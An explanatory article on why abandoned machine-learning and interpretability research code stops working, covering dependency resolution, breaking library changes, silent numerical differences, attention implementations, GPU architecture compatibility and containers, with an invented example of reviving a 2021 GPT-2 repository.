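# Software rot in abandoned research code and interpretability tools

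## What has to stay in place for old research code to run?

Software rot occurs when a program stops working because something it depends on has changed, even though the program itself has not. An unchanged script that trained a neural network in 2019 may fail at its first line in 2026. Research code suffers from this more than most software. Companies pay people to maintain the programs they sell, but a research team usually writes code to get one result, publishes the paper and turns to something else. According to *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021), graduate students and postdocs write much of this code on the side and then move on.

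Almost every research program has dependencies, which are libraries or other software it needs in order to run. For example, a script that calls PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, depends on PyTorch, which has dependencies of its own. The environment is the full set of software versions, drivers and settings in which the code runs. Code that works on one researcher's machine may fail on another's because their environments differ.

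### Hinsen's account of software collapse

Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the CNRS Centre for Molecular Biophysics in France, thinks "rot" is the wrong word. Food rots because fungi and bacteria transform it, whereas an old program on a disk stays the same while the things it depends on change. In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), he proposed the term "software collapse", comparing the program to a house in an earthquake. His *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019) traces the older metaphor to the 1983 edition of the Hacker's Dictionary, where it was a joke among experts who understood the phenomenon. He objects that outsiders who take the joke literally will look for damage in the old file, where there is none. Both terms refer to the same problem, and people still use the older one.

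Hinsen divides scientific software into four layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure that scientists share with everybody else, such as the operating system and compilers. The second is general scientific infrastructure, such as NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers; PyTorch would belong here too. The third contains the tools of a particular discipline, which in interpretability research would include libraries for reading a model's internal activity. The top layer consists of the project-specific scripts, notebooks and small utilities that produced one paper's results.

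Software in each layer depends on all the layers below it, so a change in any of them can break it. The project's own scripts are at the top, which makes them the most exposed, and almost nobody maintains them after the project ends. Hinsen attributes the continuing changes in the lower layers to commercial interests (a company that controls a platform may gain from changing it) and to security fixes, whose effects spread upward. He most sharply criticizes scientists who develop the shared libraries and conclude that, since stability seems impossible anyway, one more incompatible change will do no great harm.

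Age alone explains little about whether code still runs. Hinsen has asked elsewhere why 40-year-old Fortran code is easier to run than ten-year-old Python code, and he suspects that growing complexity only amplifies some other cause. Banks have kept programs in COBOL, another old language, running for decades. A house owner in an earthquake zone builds on firm ground or builds a sturdier house, but software developers mostly repair damage as it comes or start again from scratch. Scripts behind a finished paper are seldom repaired.

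### What a machine-learning result rests on

A machine-learning result needs everything in Hinsen's stack and some things outside it. In all, it needs the authors' code, the libraries that code calls, a version of the programming language that those libraries support, the driver through which the operating system controls the graphics processor (GPU), the model's weights, the data, and often a service that a company hosts.

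The software on this list also has to be compatible, which is harder than having all of it. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) classified the difficulties developers had when reusing other people's trained models. Of the 118 difficulties that concerned the software environment, the largest group, 42, were incompatibilities between two libraries or between a library and the Python version, the model or the operating system. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, also caused problems.

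A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files separate from the code, often on another site because of their size. Anyone without them must train the model again. In *MADE* (2026), a test of an automated system for deploying models from research repositories, missing or unresolvable weights accounted for half of the failed deployments. Later steps may be less reliable than that share suggests, since a deployment that stopped for lack of weights never reached them and might have failed there too. *ReproRepo* (2026), an audit of published repositories, describes a paper whose main result nobody can regenerate from its repository. Readers can only check the finished weights, and only while an outside link works.

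Data and hardware can become unavailable even when the code survives. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes rerunning code that OpenAI released in 2019 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's judgments of its output. Some of the data was corrupt or lost, so the engineers substituted similar datasets, which may have affected the results. They could run the program only on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, a configuration that only one cloud provider offered.

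Code that relies on a hosted service may be impossible to rerun once the provider shuts the service down. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Old models are already gone*, quotes the company's notice that it would shut down text-davinci-003 and a series of other models on January 4, 2024. OpenAI had never released their weights, so experiments that called these models can't be rerun on them now, even if the researchers preserved everything else. A service that is still running can also be inaccessible to people without the right credentials. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) examined notebooks behind biomedical papers and found that some needed credentials for Amazon's cloud.

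### Four levels of "still works"

Whether old code still works depends on what one wants from it. Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, set out five demands on scientific code, from running a second time to surviving an independent reimplementation. Gatto, in *The tragic death of open source research software*, goes down a similar ladder from the user's side: the software is gone, or it will not install, or it installs and does not work, or it works and the results make no sense. For research tools that somebody may want to take up again, four levels will do:

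1. It installs or builds. The installation commands finish without an error.
2. It runs to the end. The main script or notebook finishes and produces output.
3. It gives the original numbers, exactly or within a stated tolerance.
4. It can be applied to current models, including models that appeared after the code did.

This order reflects usefulness more than strict logic. A tool might well run on a new model even if nobody can reproduce its original numbers, but then it is hard to tell whether the new output means anything. The distinctions also matter for counting outcomes. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, lists runs that finished with results outside the tolerance separately from failures to build.

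Even recent research code can install cleanly and still fail to run. In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set up 44 research repositories, including Sapiens, from Facebook's research group. Sapiens needs a computer-vision library called mmcv. Importing mmcv can succeed even when its compiled GPU routines are missing, and whoever installs it has to choose or build routines that match the exact versions of PyTorch and CUDA. Two agents failed to do this. Each had installed more than 11 gigabytes of software and PyTorch could access the GPU, but training stopped as soon as the script called the missing routines. Across the whole set, the agents got PyTorch to access the GPU in 80 to 93 percent of repositories, but completed a real run on one GPU in only 42 to 49 percent. All the repositories date from 2024 or later, so software rot contributed little to these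 failures.

Old code that still runs may give different numbers than it used to. Benureau and Rougier show this with a dozen-line Python program that takes ten random steps, each of +1 or −1, and prints the position after every step. They fixed the seed, the starting value that makes a random sequence repeat. Even so, the walk ends at −2 under Python 2.7 to 3.2 and at 0 under Python 3.3 to 3.6. Python's developers had changed its random number generator in between, and the program runs without an error message in both cases.

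Exact agreement is even harder with large models. According to the PyTorch project's own guidance, as summarized in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and one release, but there is generally no guarantee of identical results across GPU designs or PyTorch versions. This is why the third level allows a tolerance. The old number is also not always the right one. Boettiger (2014) observes in *An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* that some dependency updates fix real bugs, and researchers will want to know whether a result still holds after the fix.

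A larger discrepancy turned up when Hugging Face engineers rewrote OpenAI's RLHF code in PyTorch. The original used TensorFlow 1, an older library. Both libraries offer an optimizer called Adam, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Adam divides each change by √v + ε, where v is a running average of squared gradients and ε is a small constant. TensorFlow adds ε unchanged, while PyTorch in effect adds ε·√(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps so far and β₂ is a setting just below 1. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, the square root is about 0.03 on the first step and comes close to 1 only after a few thousand, so the same ε allows larger changes early in training in PyTorch. After two epochs, a measure of how far the model had moved was 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.0004 with TensorFlow's. The engineers fixed this by writing a TensorFlow-style Adam for PyTorch. The discrepancy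 visibly disturbed training on the largest GPT-2 model but hardly affected performance on the smallest.

Hosted models can cause the same kind of silent failure. In 2023, OpenAI published a method in which one language model describes what makes a neuron in another model fire. A simulator then predicts the neuron's activity from the description alone, and more accurate predictions earn the description a higher score. The simulator relied on the probabilities that a hosted model assigned to the words of its own prompt. According to *Activation Server*, the documentation for part of a later release, the relevant models no longer return those probabilities. The replacement is slower and less reliable, and for many requests it logs an error and returns zero for every word. A user who does not read the log could mistake those zeros for a finding about the neuron.

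Code that still reproduces its original results may not work on any newer model. LM-Debugger, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, let users see how each layer of a language model changes its prediction of the next word, and intervene. According to InfoQ (2022), it supported any GPT-2 model in the Hugging Face format and could handle others "with only a few local modifications." Such a tool locates the parts of a model by their names and shapes, and newer families of models name and arrange their parts differently. Even if few modifications are needed, someone who understands both the tool and the new model has to make them.

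### Why alignment research has a stake in this

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and interpretability, one branch of it, studies what goes on inside them. Teams in both drop lines of work when people leave, money runs out or priorities shift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more immediately practical problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Dropped work sometimes comes back. Interpretability began with individual neurons, then largely abandoned them for features that a second model extracts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) now argues for studying neurons directly again, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,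 Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) retests three of the old objections to doing so. Shone and Dunlap note that the field moved away from neurons partly because automated explanations often fitted them poorly. That finding came from the same OpenAI work whose scoring method no longer runs as published on the company's models, so anyone who wants to recheck it has to rebuild the method first. Shone and Dunlap would have needed their own new methods even if the old tools still worked, but reviving a line of research takes less work when the old experiments can be rerun without repairs.

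### An invented example: the 2021 repository

Suppose a doctoral student and two colleagues published a paper in 2021 on the inner workings of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. NVIDIA's *GPT-2* lists versions with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to analyze. The three researchers put their code on GitHub and have not updated it since.

A file in the repository lists the dependencies, with no version for PyTorch or NumPy and "4.0 or higher" for Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a forum discussion of his article, *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, Hinsen described such lists as typical of computational science. The main experiment is in a notebook on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines, where Google selects the versions of Python and many libraries. GPT-2's original weights are unlikely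 to be lost, since Hugging Face hosts a public copy. But the paper's results come from a version that the student trained further, and those weights are on her personal drive, linked from the repository's README.

In December 2026 another group wants to continue the work. The installer will pick recent versions of all three libraries, and the authors never ran the code with those versions. Even if the installation succeeds, the notebook may stop halfway. If it finishes, the group needs the student's weights to compare its numbers with the published ones. The link to the drive now leads to a request for permission, and the email address on the paper belongs to a university that the student left in 2023. Without the weights, the group has to repeat the training, and it doesn't know the random seed. It would then have a tool for GPT-2, but the models it wants to study are five years newer.

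## How does code break when nobody has changed it?

Many of the failures in the invented 2021 repository start with the installer's choice of library versions.

### How an installer reads "torch>=1.8"

The line "torch>=1.8" means version 1.8 of PyTorch or any later one. Python's standard installer, pip, has to choose one specific version of every package listed this way and of every package those packages need, a process called dependency resolution.

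pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* describes two components. The finder looks up which versions the online package index offers, skips files marked for other versions of Python, and passes on the rest with the latest version first. The resolver takes the first candidate, fetches that version's own list of dependencies, and repeats the procedure for each of them. When two choices turn out to be incompatible, it goes back and tries an older version. pip's *Dependency Resolution* illustrates this with a made-up package called tea, which needs a spoon and a cup. pip takes the newest cup, version 3.22.0, finds that it does not go with the spoon it has already chosen, and downloads older and older cups until one fits.

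pip chooses package versions regardless of the age of the code that needs them. In late 2021, it installed PyTorch 1.10 for "torch>=1.8". Now it installs 2.15.0, which came out on October 28, 2026 and, according to PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), needs Python 3.11 or later. On a machine with Python 3.10, pip skips that release and installs an older one, so two people can run the same command on the same day and get different versions. Switching to uv, a newer alternative to pip, doesn't help much because it also generally takes the latest versions, as Astral's *Resolver internals* explains.

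The repository's file is looser than this example, since it gives no version for PyTorch or NumPy. It requires Transformers "4.0 or higher", which allows version 5.22.0, listed in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) under October 29, 2026. An upper limit of "<5" would have excluded version 5. But nobody could know in 2021 what version 5 would break, and pip's guidance generally discourages upper limits because they make conflicts harder to resolve.

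pip can avoid only the conflicts that packages declare, and a package from 2021 could not declare a conflict with something that appeared in 2024. Some requirements also go undeclared for other reasons. Transformers has needed PyTorch 2.4 or later since a release described in Hugging Face's *New Model additions*, but PyTorch is an optional extra of the Transformers package. Unless the user asks for that extra, pip does not compare the two, and an old PyTorch can end up next to a new Transformers without any complaint during installation.

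### Breaks that stop the program

Python looks up a function or class by name when the code uses it. If a library's developers have removed or renamed it, the program stops there with an error. The same Transformers release removed a class called AnnotionFormat, a misspelling of AnnotationFormat. The correctly spelled class does the same job, but any script that uses the old spelling now fails. Developers usually add warnings several releases before they remove a name, but people whose projects ended in 2021 no longer run their code regularly, so they don't see them.

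Such errors are common in old notebooks. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) reran thousands of notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in a recent environment. In the 7,402 failed notebooks that they then tried to repair, they counted 19,923 attribute errors, which Python raises when code looks up a function or value that an object does not have. They also counted 51,772 name errors, but many of these may be after-effects of earlier failures, because the test continued past failing cells and later cells may have needed names that the failed cells should have defined.

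A binary incompatibility can break a program even when every name it uses still exists. Large parts of PyTorch and many other Python libraries are compiled into machine instructions before release. Compiled code that exchanges data with NumPy depends on exactly how NumPy arranges its arrays and functions in memory. NumPy 2.0 changed that arrangement in June 2024, so libraries compiled for NumPy 1 may crash or fail to work with NumPy 2. Developers could often fix this by recompiling their libraries, but nobody does that for an old release.

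This can happen to careful users too. Suppose the group that wants to continue the 2021 work requests exactly PyTorch 1.8 on Python 3.9 but, like the original file, doesn't specify a NumPy version. PyTorch 1.8 requires NumPy but doesn't specify a version either, so pip installs 2.0.2, the newest that supports Python 3.9, and reports success. The incompatibility appears when the script runs. The usual fix is to install "numpy<2", which PyTorch's instructions still recommend for NumPy incompatibility errors when building the project's documentation.

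The group would not get that far on a current version of Python. Developers distribute compiled libraries as files called wheels, each built for one version of Python and one type of machine. PyTorch 1.8 has no wheels for versions after Python 3.9, so under Python 3.12 pip finds no matching file and the installation fails. The group must then either install an old Python or compile PyTorch from source. Jin and colleagues tried to give 12,720 notebooks the library versions of their time, but could not build an environment for 253 of them because versions conflicted or old wheels were unavailable.

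A library can also keep a function but change its default behavior. PyTorch's torch.load reads saved weights from disk in a Python format called pickle. Pickle files can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. Version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on January 29, changed the default of a setting called weights_only from false to true. By default, the function now accepts only arrays of numbers and a few other simple types. Anyone who saved a whole model object, a common shortcut, gets an error when loading it, although the file is intact. If the student in the example shares her weights, the group may see this error, and it can set weights_only back to false if it trusts her. The change is a security fix, which Hinsen counts among the causes of software collapse.

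Version 5 of Transformers, released in January 2026, made many such changes at once. It was the first major release in five years, and Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* counts 1,200 commits since the previous minor release. Version 5 removed two common arguments for loading a model in compressed form. It also removed direct access to rope_theta, a setting many models use to encode the position of words, so code that reads it now stops with an attribute error. Hugging Face also moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week, to make new models available sooner.

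Comparing old and new models can require incompatible versions of the same library. The *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for LMMs Engine, a training tool, lists several model families that need a version of Transformers below 5.0, and it lists Qwen3.5 as needing 5.3 or later. No single environment satisfies both requirements, so a group that wants to run an old experiment on an old and a new model may need to set up two environments before changing any of the experiment's code.

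### The labels from 1 to 7

One of the notebooks that Jin and colleagues reran shows both a break and its repair. It was an entry in a December 2021 Kaggle competition to predict Cover_Type, a category numbered from 1 to 7. The notebook loads the training data, sets up a classifier from XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, and tests it on part of the data. The notebook then trains it on all the data and writes the predictions to a file, which scored 0.87511 on Kaggle.

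In the new environment, the same notebook failed at the training step on the same data. Older versions of XGBoost accepted labels with any numbering and converted them internally. Newer versions require consecutive whole numbers starting from 0, so they reject labels numbered 1 to 7.

The repair renumbers the labels from 1 through 7 to 0 through 6 before training. It also has to convert the predictions back to the original numbering before the notebook writes its file. If somebody forgets the second step, the obvious failure goes away, but every prediction is one too low and no error message appears.

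The repaired notebook scored 0.93778, up from 0.87511. Jin and colleagues divide the difference by the original score, which gives a deviation of about 7 percent. They accept deviations of up to 10 percent, so this notebook counts as reproduced. They allow this much because Kaggle does not publish the test answers for many competitions, so they graded on a held-out part of the training data instead. The score may have risen because of that substitution, because newer XGBoost versions train differently, or both. In a study that reports a difference of three percentage points between two methods, a shift of this size could hide that difference or create a false one.

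### Programs that run and give other numbers

Error messages are a poor guide to whether a result survived. In that study, 3,828 notebooks ran in the recent environment without error, but 762 of them, about a fifth, produced a score more than 10 percent away from the original. That is only a rough count of silent failures, because some of the differences may again come from the substitute test data and the 10 percent threshold misses smaller changes. Another 1,494 notebooks raised errors but still scored within 10 percent of the original, because an error in a plot, for example, need not affect the predictions.

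Transformers 5 silently changed the default numerical precision of the models it loads, which matters for work on model internals. Earlier versions of the library loaded every model in the 32-bit format float32 unless the user chose another format. Version 5 defaults to the format the model was saved in, often the 16-bit format bfloat16. Converting bfloat16 weights to float32 doesn't change their values, but calculations in bfloat16 are rounded more coarsely. Between 1 and 2, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a result of 1.003 becomes exactly 1. In float32, the gap is about 0.0000001.

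This would not affect the 2021 group's GPT-2, because its public weights are in float32. The successors would encounter it when they moved to a newer model. An experiment that subtracts two nearly equal activations, one from a normal run and one from a run with a small intervention, could then return zero where it used to return a small effect.

The decode function, which turns a model's numerical output back into text, changed as well. In Hugging Face's example, decoding two texts at once used to return a single joined string and now returns a list of two strings. A script that measures the length of the result would have counted characters before and would now count texts, and Python raises no error in either case.

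Minor releases can have similar effects. A user in the forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* found that GPT-2 gave different outputs under Transformers 4.39.2 and 4.48.0, both of which satisfy "4.0 or higher", and traced the change to the step from 4.41 to 4.42. Only the outputs at masked positions differed. These positions are typically padding, which is filler added to make texts the same length. Carefully written code ignores them, but code that averages over every position would produce a different average.

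### How far one hosted environment moved

The main experiment in the 2021 repository runs on Google Colab, with library versions that Google selects. Google Colab's *Release notes* (2025) let readers compare the versions a notebook received in October 2023 with those it received in August 2025.

| | October 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| PyTorch | 2.1.0 | 2.8.0 |
| NumPy | 1.23.5 | 2.0.2 |
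| TensorFlow | 2.14.0 | 2.19.0 |
| XGBoost | 2.0.0 | 3.0.4 |
| Transformers | not preinstalled | 4.55.4 |

The NumPy figure for 2023 comes from that August's entry. The next NumPy entry, a year later, starts from version 1.25.2, so Google made at least one change that the notes omit. Anyone reconstructing an old Colab session can't rely on the notes to list every change.

Google also changed several packages at once. On April 9, 2025, it moved Colab to Python 3.11, NumPy from 1.26.4 to 2.0.2, and PyTorch from 2.5.1 to 2.6.0. A notebook that worked the week before could run into the binary incompatibility and the stricter torch.load on the same day. In March 2023, Colab had moved XGBoost from 0.90 to 1.7.4 in a single step, past the release that began rejecting labels such as 1 to 7.

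Google does respond when an update causes trouble. In August 2022 it upgraded TensorFlow and a library of notebook controls, then reversed both upgrades after users reported problems. This protects notebooks in daily use, but does little for one that nobody opens until 2026. Colab now lets users select an earlier environment, but each one remains available for only a year after its release, according to Google Colab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

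### Code that reaches inside the model

Most users of a language model send it text and read the text or probabilities it returns. Library developers try to keep this interface stable because so many programs use it. Interpretability tools need access to the model's intermediate computations, so they depend on internal details of the library that developers feel free to change.

PyTorch builds a model from nested modules, and a tool can attach a function, called a hook, to any of them. Whenever the module runs, the hook receives its output and can record or alter it. The tool finds the module by its path, which depends on how developers organized the code. In Transformers, the sixth layer's attention module is at transformer.h.5.attn in GPT-2 and at model.layers.5.self_attn in Llama, Meta's family of models. If a developer splits a module in two or merges it with its neighbor, the model can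 still give the same answers, but the tool may find nothing at the old path, or find a module whose output means something different.

Library developers fairly often change internal classes, usually for speed or to simplify their own work. In the thread *Issue with LlamaSdpaAttention Not Being Utilized*, a user running Transformers 4.48.3 found that a Llama model contained the class LlamaAttention instead of LlamaSdpaAttention. A tool that attaches hooks to modules with the older class name would attach none, and might then finish normally with an empty record.

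Version 5 added a loading mechanism that can reshape, merge and split layers while it reads a model's weights from disk. Hugging Face's example merges an attention module's query, key and value layers into one. A hook on the query layer would then have nothing to attach to, even though the weights file still stores the three layers separately.

The same release removed head masking, which let users switch off chosen attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between words. Switching off a head and measuring how the output changes is a basic way to find out what the head does. Hugging Face explained that only a few old models supported the feature and advised people who needed it to stay on version 4. GPT-2, the model studied in the invented paper, was one of the models that supported it.

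Old head-masking code may fail silently. All models in version 5 accept additional named arguments, so a call that still passes a head mask may run without applying it. The output would then be the same with and without the mask, and the experimenter would conclude that the head does nothing. To catch this before rerunning such an experiment, one can mask every head in a layer and check that the output changes.

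### The missing attention matrix

Many interpretability tools draw or analyze attention matrices. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token i, an attention head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It compares token i with token j through the score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of these vectors, and turns the scores into weights:

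aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights aᵢⱼ form the attention matrix and show how much token i draws on token j. A tool that shows "what the model is looking at" is displaying these weights.

The straightforward routine, which Transformers calls "eager", computes the whole attention matrix and then uses it. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so saving all its attention matrices for one full-length text takes about 151 million numbers, or 604 megabytes in float32. Each matrix grows with the square of the text's length, so current models with long inputs need far more memory.

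Faster routines avoid storing the attention matrix. They process the keys and values in blocks and keep three things for each token: the largest score so far, m; the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ − m); and the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ − m)vⱼ. When a later block contains a larger score, the routine multiplies both sums by exp(m_old − m_new) to rescale them. At the end it divides the second sum by the first to get the head's output, which is the same as before up to rounding. The routine uses every weight but never stores the full matrix, so it can't return it. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several of these routines, including PyTorch's built-in SDPA (scaled dot product attention).

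The switch to SDPA had no downside for people who only wanted text from the model, but it could break tools that read the attention matrix. The effect depended on the model and the version of Transformers. Some versions went back to the eager routine whenever a program requested attention weights. Others could stop with an error saying that SDPA doesn't support the request, which is the easiest outcome to deal with because the message also includes the fix.

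Going back to the eager routine caused a subtler bug. A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, and a mask normally blocks them. SDPA can block them without an explicit mask, so the code sometimes skipped it. When a program requested attention weights, the code switched to the eager routine, and the mask could be missing. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected this in Llama and in Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo, which had copied the same logic. It also added tests that the two routines give matching outputs. Until then, requesting the attention weights could change what the model computed, so a researcher could have been studying a model that behaved differently from the one everyone else was running.

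In version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, did not return its attention weights even when a program requested them. Two of its components computed the weights but did not pass them on. *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected this in a later release, so whether a CLIP tool works can depend on which release the installer chose.

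Users can often get the matrix back by setting attn_implementation to "eager" when they load the model. The same setting restored the old GPT-2 outputs for the user who had noticed the change at masked positions. With this setting, the model runs more slowly and uses more memory, which hardly matters for a model as small as GPT-2. A notebook written in 2021 could not have included the setting because Transformers did not yet have it.

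## Why does old code fail on new graphics cards?

Installing library versions from 2021 avoids most of the changes described above, but it also installs a PyTorch package compiled before many of today's GPUs existed. This rarely matters on a CPU, because new CPUs still run the instructions of older ones, but GPU instructions change between generations and sometimes within one.

### From source code to machine code

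Functions that run on a GPU are called kernels (unrelated to operating system kernels). CUDA's compiler translates GPU kernels in two stages, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*. The compiler first turns the source code, typically C++, into PTX, an assembly language for an imaginary GPU. A second program, ptxas, then turns the PTX into machine code for one real type of GPU.

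Each NVIDIA GPU has a version number called its compute capability. The V100 has 7.0, the A100 8.0, the RTX 3090 8.6, the H100 9.0 and the RTX 5090 12.0. The label sm_86 means machine code for capability 8.6, and compute_86 means PTX for the same capability.

Machine code runs only on GPUs with the same major capability number and an equal or higher minor number. Code for sm_86 therefore runs on a GPU with capability 8.9, but not on 8.0 or 9.0. PTX lasts longer because the driver can compile it for any GPU of equal or higher capability when the program starts. PTX for compute_70, which targets 2017 hardware, can still run on a 12.0 card. But some PTX uses features specific to one generation. For example, PTX for compute_90a works on Hopper, the H100's generation, but not on the later Blackwell cards.

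A program can include machine code for several GPUs along with PTX. When it launches a kernel, CUDA uses machine code that fits the GPU if there is any, and otherwise compiles the PTX. If the program has neither, the launch fails, as NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026) explains. NVIDIA recommends that all developers include PTX.

PyTorch packages consist mostly of machine code. In *Reduce TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST?*, Heimes quotes the targets of PyTorch 2.7.1 for CUDA 12.8 as 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 10.0 and 12.0, with PTX only for 12.0. Each additional target makes the package larger and slower to build. PTX for 12.0 doesn't help older cards, but it may let the package run on future NVIDIA GPUs. Many earlier packages had no PTX.

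Before they start, users can call `torch.cuda.get_arch_list()` to see which GPU architectures an installed PyTorch package was built for. NVIDIA also suggests running the program with `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT=1`, which makes CUDA ignore the machine code and compile the PTX. A program without PTX then fails, even on a card it normally supports.

### A 2021 package on an H100

Suppose the group reviving the 2021 repository installs the PyTorch package that pip supplied that year, compiled with CUDA 10.2. Such a package was built for the GPU architectures sm_37, sm_50, sm_60 and sm_70, according to a PyTorch warning that a user received in the forum thread *sm_86 is not compatible with current pytorch installation*. The user had an RTX 3090, an sm_86 card that NVIDIA released in 2020, so the package was already too old for it.

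The group has an H100, with capability 9.0. The installation succeeds, and PyTorch detects the card, because detection doesn't require any kernels. The script then moves the model to the GPU and starts calculating. CUDA looks for machine code with major number 9 and finds only 3, 5, 6 and 7. It finds no PTX either, because the list has no entry that starts with "compute". The launch fails with the message "no kernel image is available for execution on the device." In *Is there a PyTorch build that supports NVIDIA RTX 5090*, the owner of an RTX 5090 reported the same message from a much newer package, whose targets ended at sm_90.

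Some operations may work before the program fails. NVIDIA includes PTX in cuBLAS, its library for matrix multiplication, so a multiplication can succeed where one of PyTorch's own kernels fails. A language model needs both, so a test that only multiplies two matrices isn't enough to show that the model will run.

The table applies NVIDIA's rule for machine code to four PyTorch packages. The targets of the last two come from PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

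| Card | 2021 package, CUDA 10.2 | PyTorch 2.0.1, CUDA 11.7 | PyTorch 2.11, CUDA 12.6 | PyTorch 2.11, CUDA 13.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (7.0) | runs | runs | runs | fails |
| T4 (7.5) | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| A100 (8.0) | fails | runs | runs | runs |
| RTX 3090 (8.6) | fails | runs | runs | runs |
| H100 (9.0) | fails | fails | runs | runs |
| RTX 5090 (12.0) | fails | fails | fails | runs |

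The T4 is the only card here that runs all four. Its generation, Turing, is close enough to the V100's to run the old machine code and just new enough for current packages to support. A Turing card is therefore a good choice for a group that wants to compare an old environment with a new one on the same hardware.

The PyTorch version number alone doesn't determine which cards work. In the thread *How to run H100 with docker in sm_86 compatibility mode?*, a user running PyTorch 2.0.1 on an H100 got the incompatibility warning. The user had installed CUDA 11.8, which supports the H100, but the PyTorch package came with its own CUDA 11.7 libraries and kernels compiled for older cards. Another user solved the problem by switching to a PyTorch build for CUDA 11.8. A dependency file that lists only "torch==2.0.1" doesn't record which CUDA version the build used.

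### New drivers, old programs and old cards

The driver is separate from the CUDA version that developers used to compile a program. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* guarantees that a newer driver runs programs compiled with an older CUDA version. An old program can therefore run under a new driver, as long as the program contains code for the card.

Running a new program on an old driver is more troublesome. According to NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*, CUDA 11 programs need at least driver 450, CUDA 12 programs 525 and CUDA 13 programs 580. Within one major version, a driver older than the program's CUDA version can run the program's machine code but can't compile its PTX. A compatibility package lets some programs run on drivers from an earlier major version, but according to NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility*, it supports only data-center GPUs and a few other products.

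NVIDIA also withdraws support for old cards. CUDA 13 can no longer compile code for anything below capability 7.5, which excludes the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Existing programs still run on those cards, but NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* lists driver 580 as the last one for them, with support until mid-2028. PyTorch followed, and its *Notice* (2026) lists version 2.14 as the last with ready-made packages for these generations. Hugging Face's engineers needed a V100, which is a Volta card, to rerun OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. Anyone who keeps V100s for that purpose has to keep old software on them too.

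### Why a container doesn't help

A container image can preserve the old PyTorch and its CUDA libraries exactly, but not the driver, because part of the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel and containers use the host machine's kernel. NVIDIA therefore instructs users of its container software to install the driver on the host, while the rest of CUDA can stay in the image.

*Code that Doesn't Rot*, an essay by a former member of a deep-learning lab, recounts that the lab adopted containers to escape dependency problems. The researchers were frustrated to find that the code inside still needed a particular driver outside the container, which they often lacked permission to change on shared clusters. NVIDIA's current rules require a minimum driver version rather than an exact match, so the problem mostly affects new container images on machines with outdated drivers.

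The more serious problem is that old images also preserve software that lacks machine code for newer cards. The first user in the H100 thread ran a CUDA 11.7 container on a host whose driver supported CUDA 12.0. The driver was new enough, but PyTorch's list of targets stopped at sm_86. Triton, a tool that compiles kernels while a program runs, also failed because the copy of ptxas it called was too old to support sm_90. In *Docker image `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.9.0` doesn't work on 5090*, an image that worked on an RTX 4090 failed on an RTX 5090 with the "no kernel image" error. The advice was to rebuild the image for the new card, which means giving up the exact snapshot.

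### Different cards, different numbers

Old code that runs on a newer card may calculate less precisely than before. The A100 and other Ampere cards introduced TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a faster way to multiply matrices of float32 numbers. TF32 keeps only 10 of float32's 23 fraction bits. Neighboring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so multiplying 1 by 1.0001 can give exactly 1.

PyTorch used TF32 by default on these cards from version 1.7. Its documentation for that release, *CUDA semantics*, reports a test that multiplied two large random matrices. With TF32, the largest error was 0.0022 of the average result; without it, the error fell to 0.000039, but the calculation took seven times as long. The developers had expected the lower precision to be harmless for most networks. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32* lists users' complaints, including incorrectly rotated coordinates and a question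 about whether changing GPUs could explain a test score of 96 instead of 88. From version 1.12, PyTorch turned TF32 off for matrix multiplication but left it on for convolutions, which image models use.

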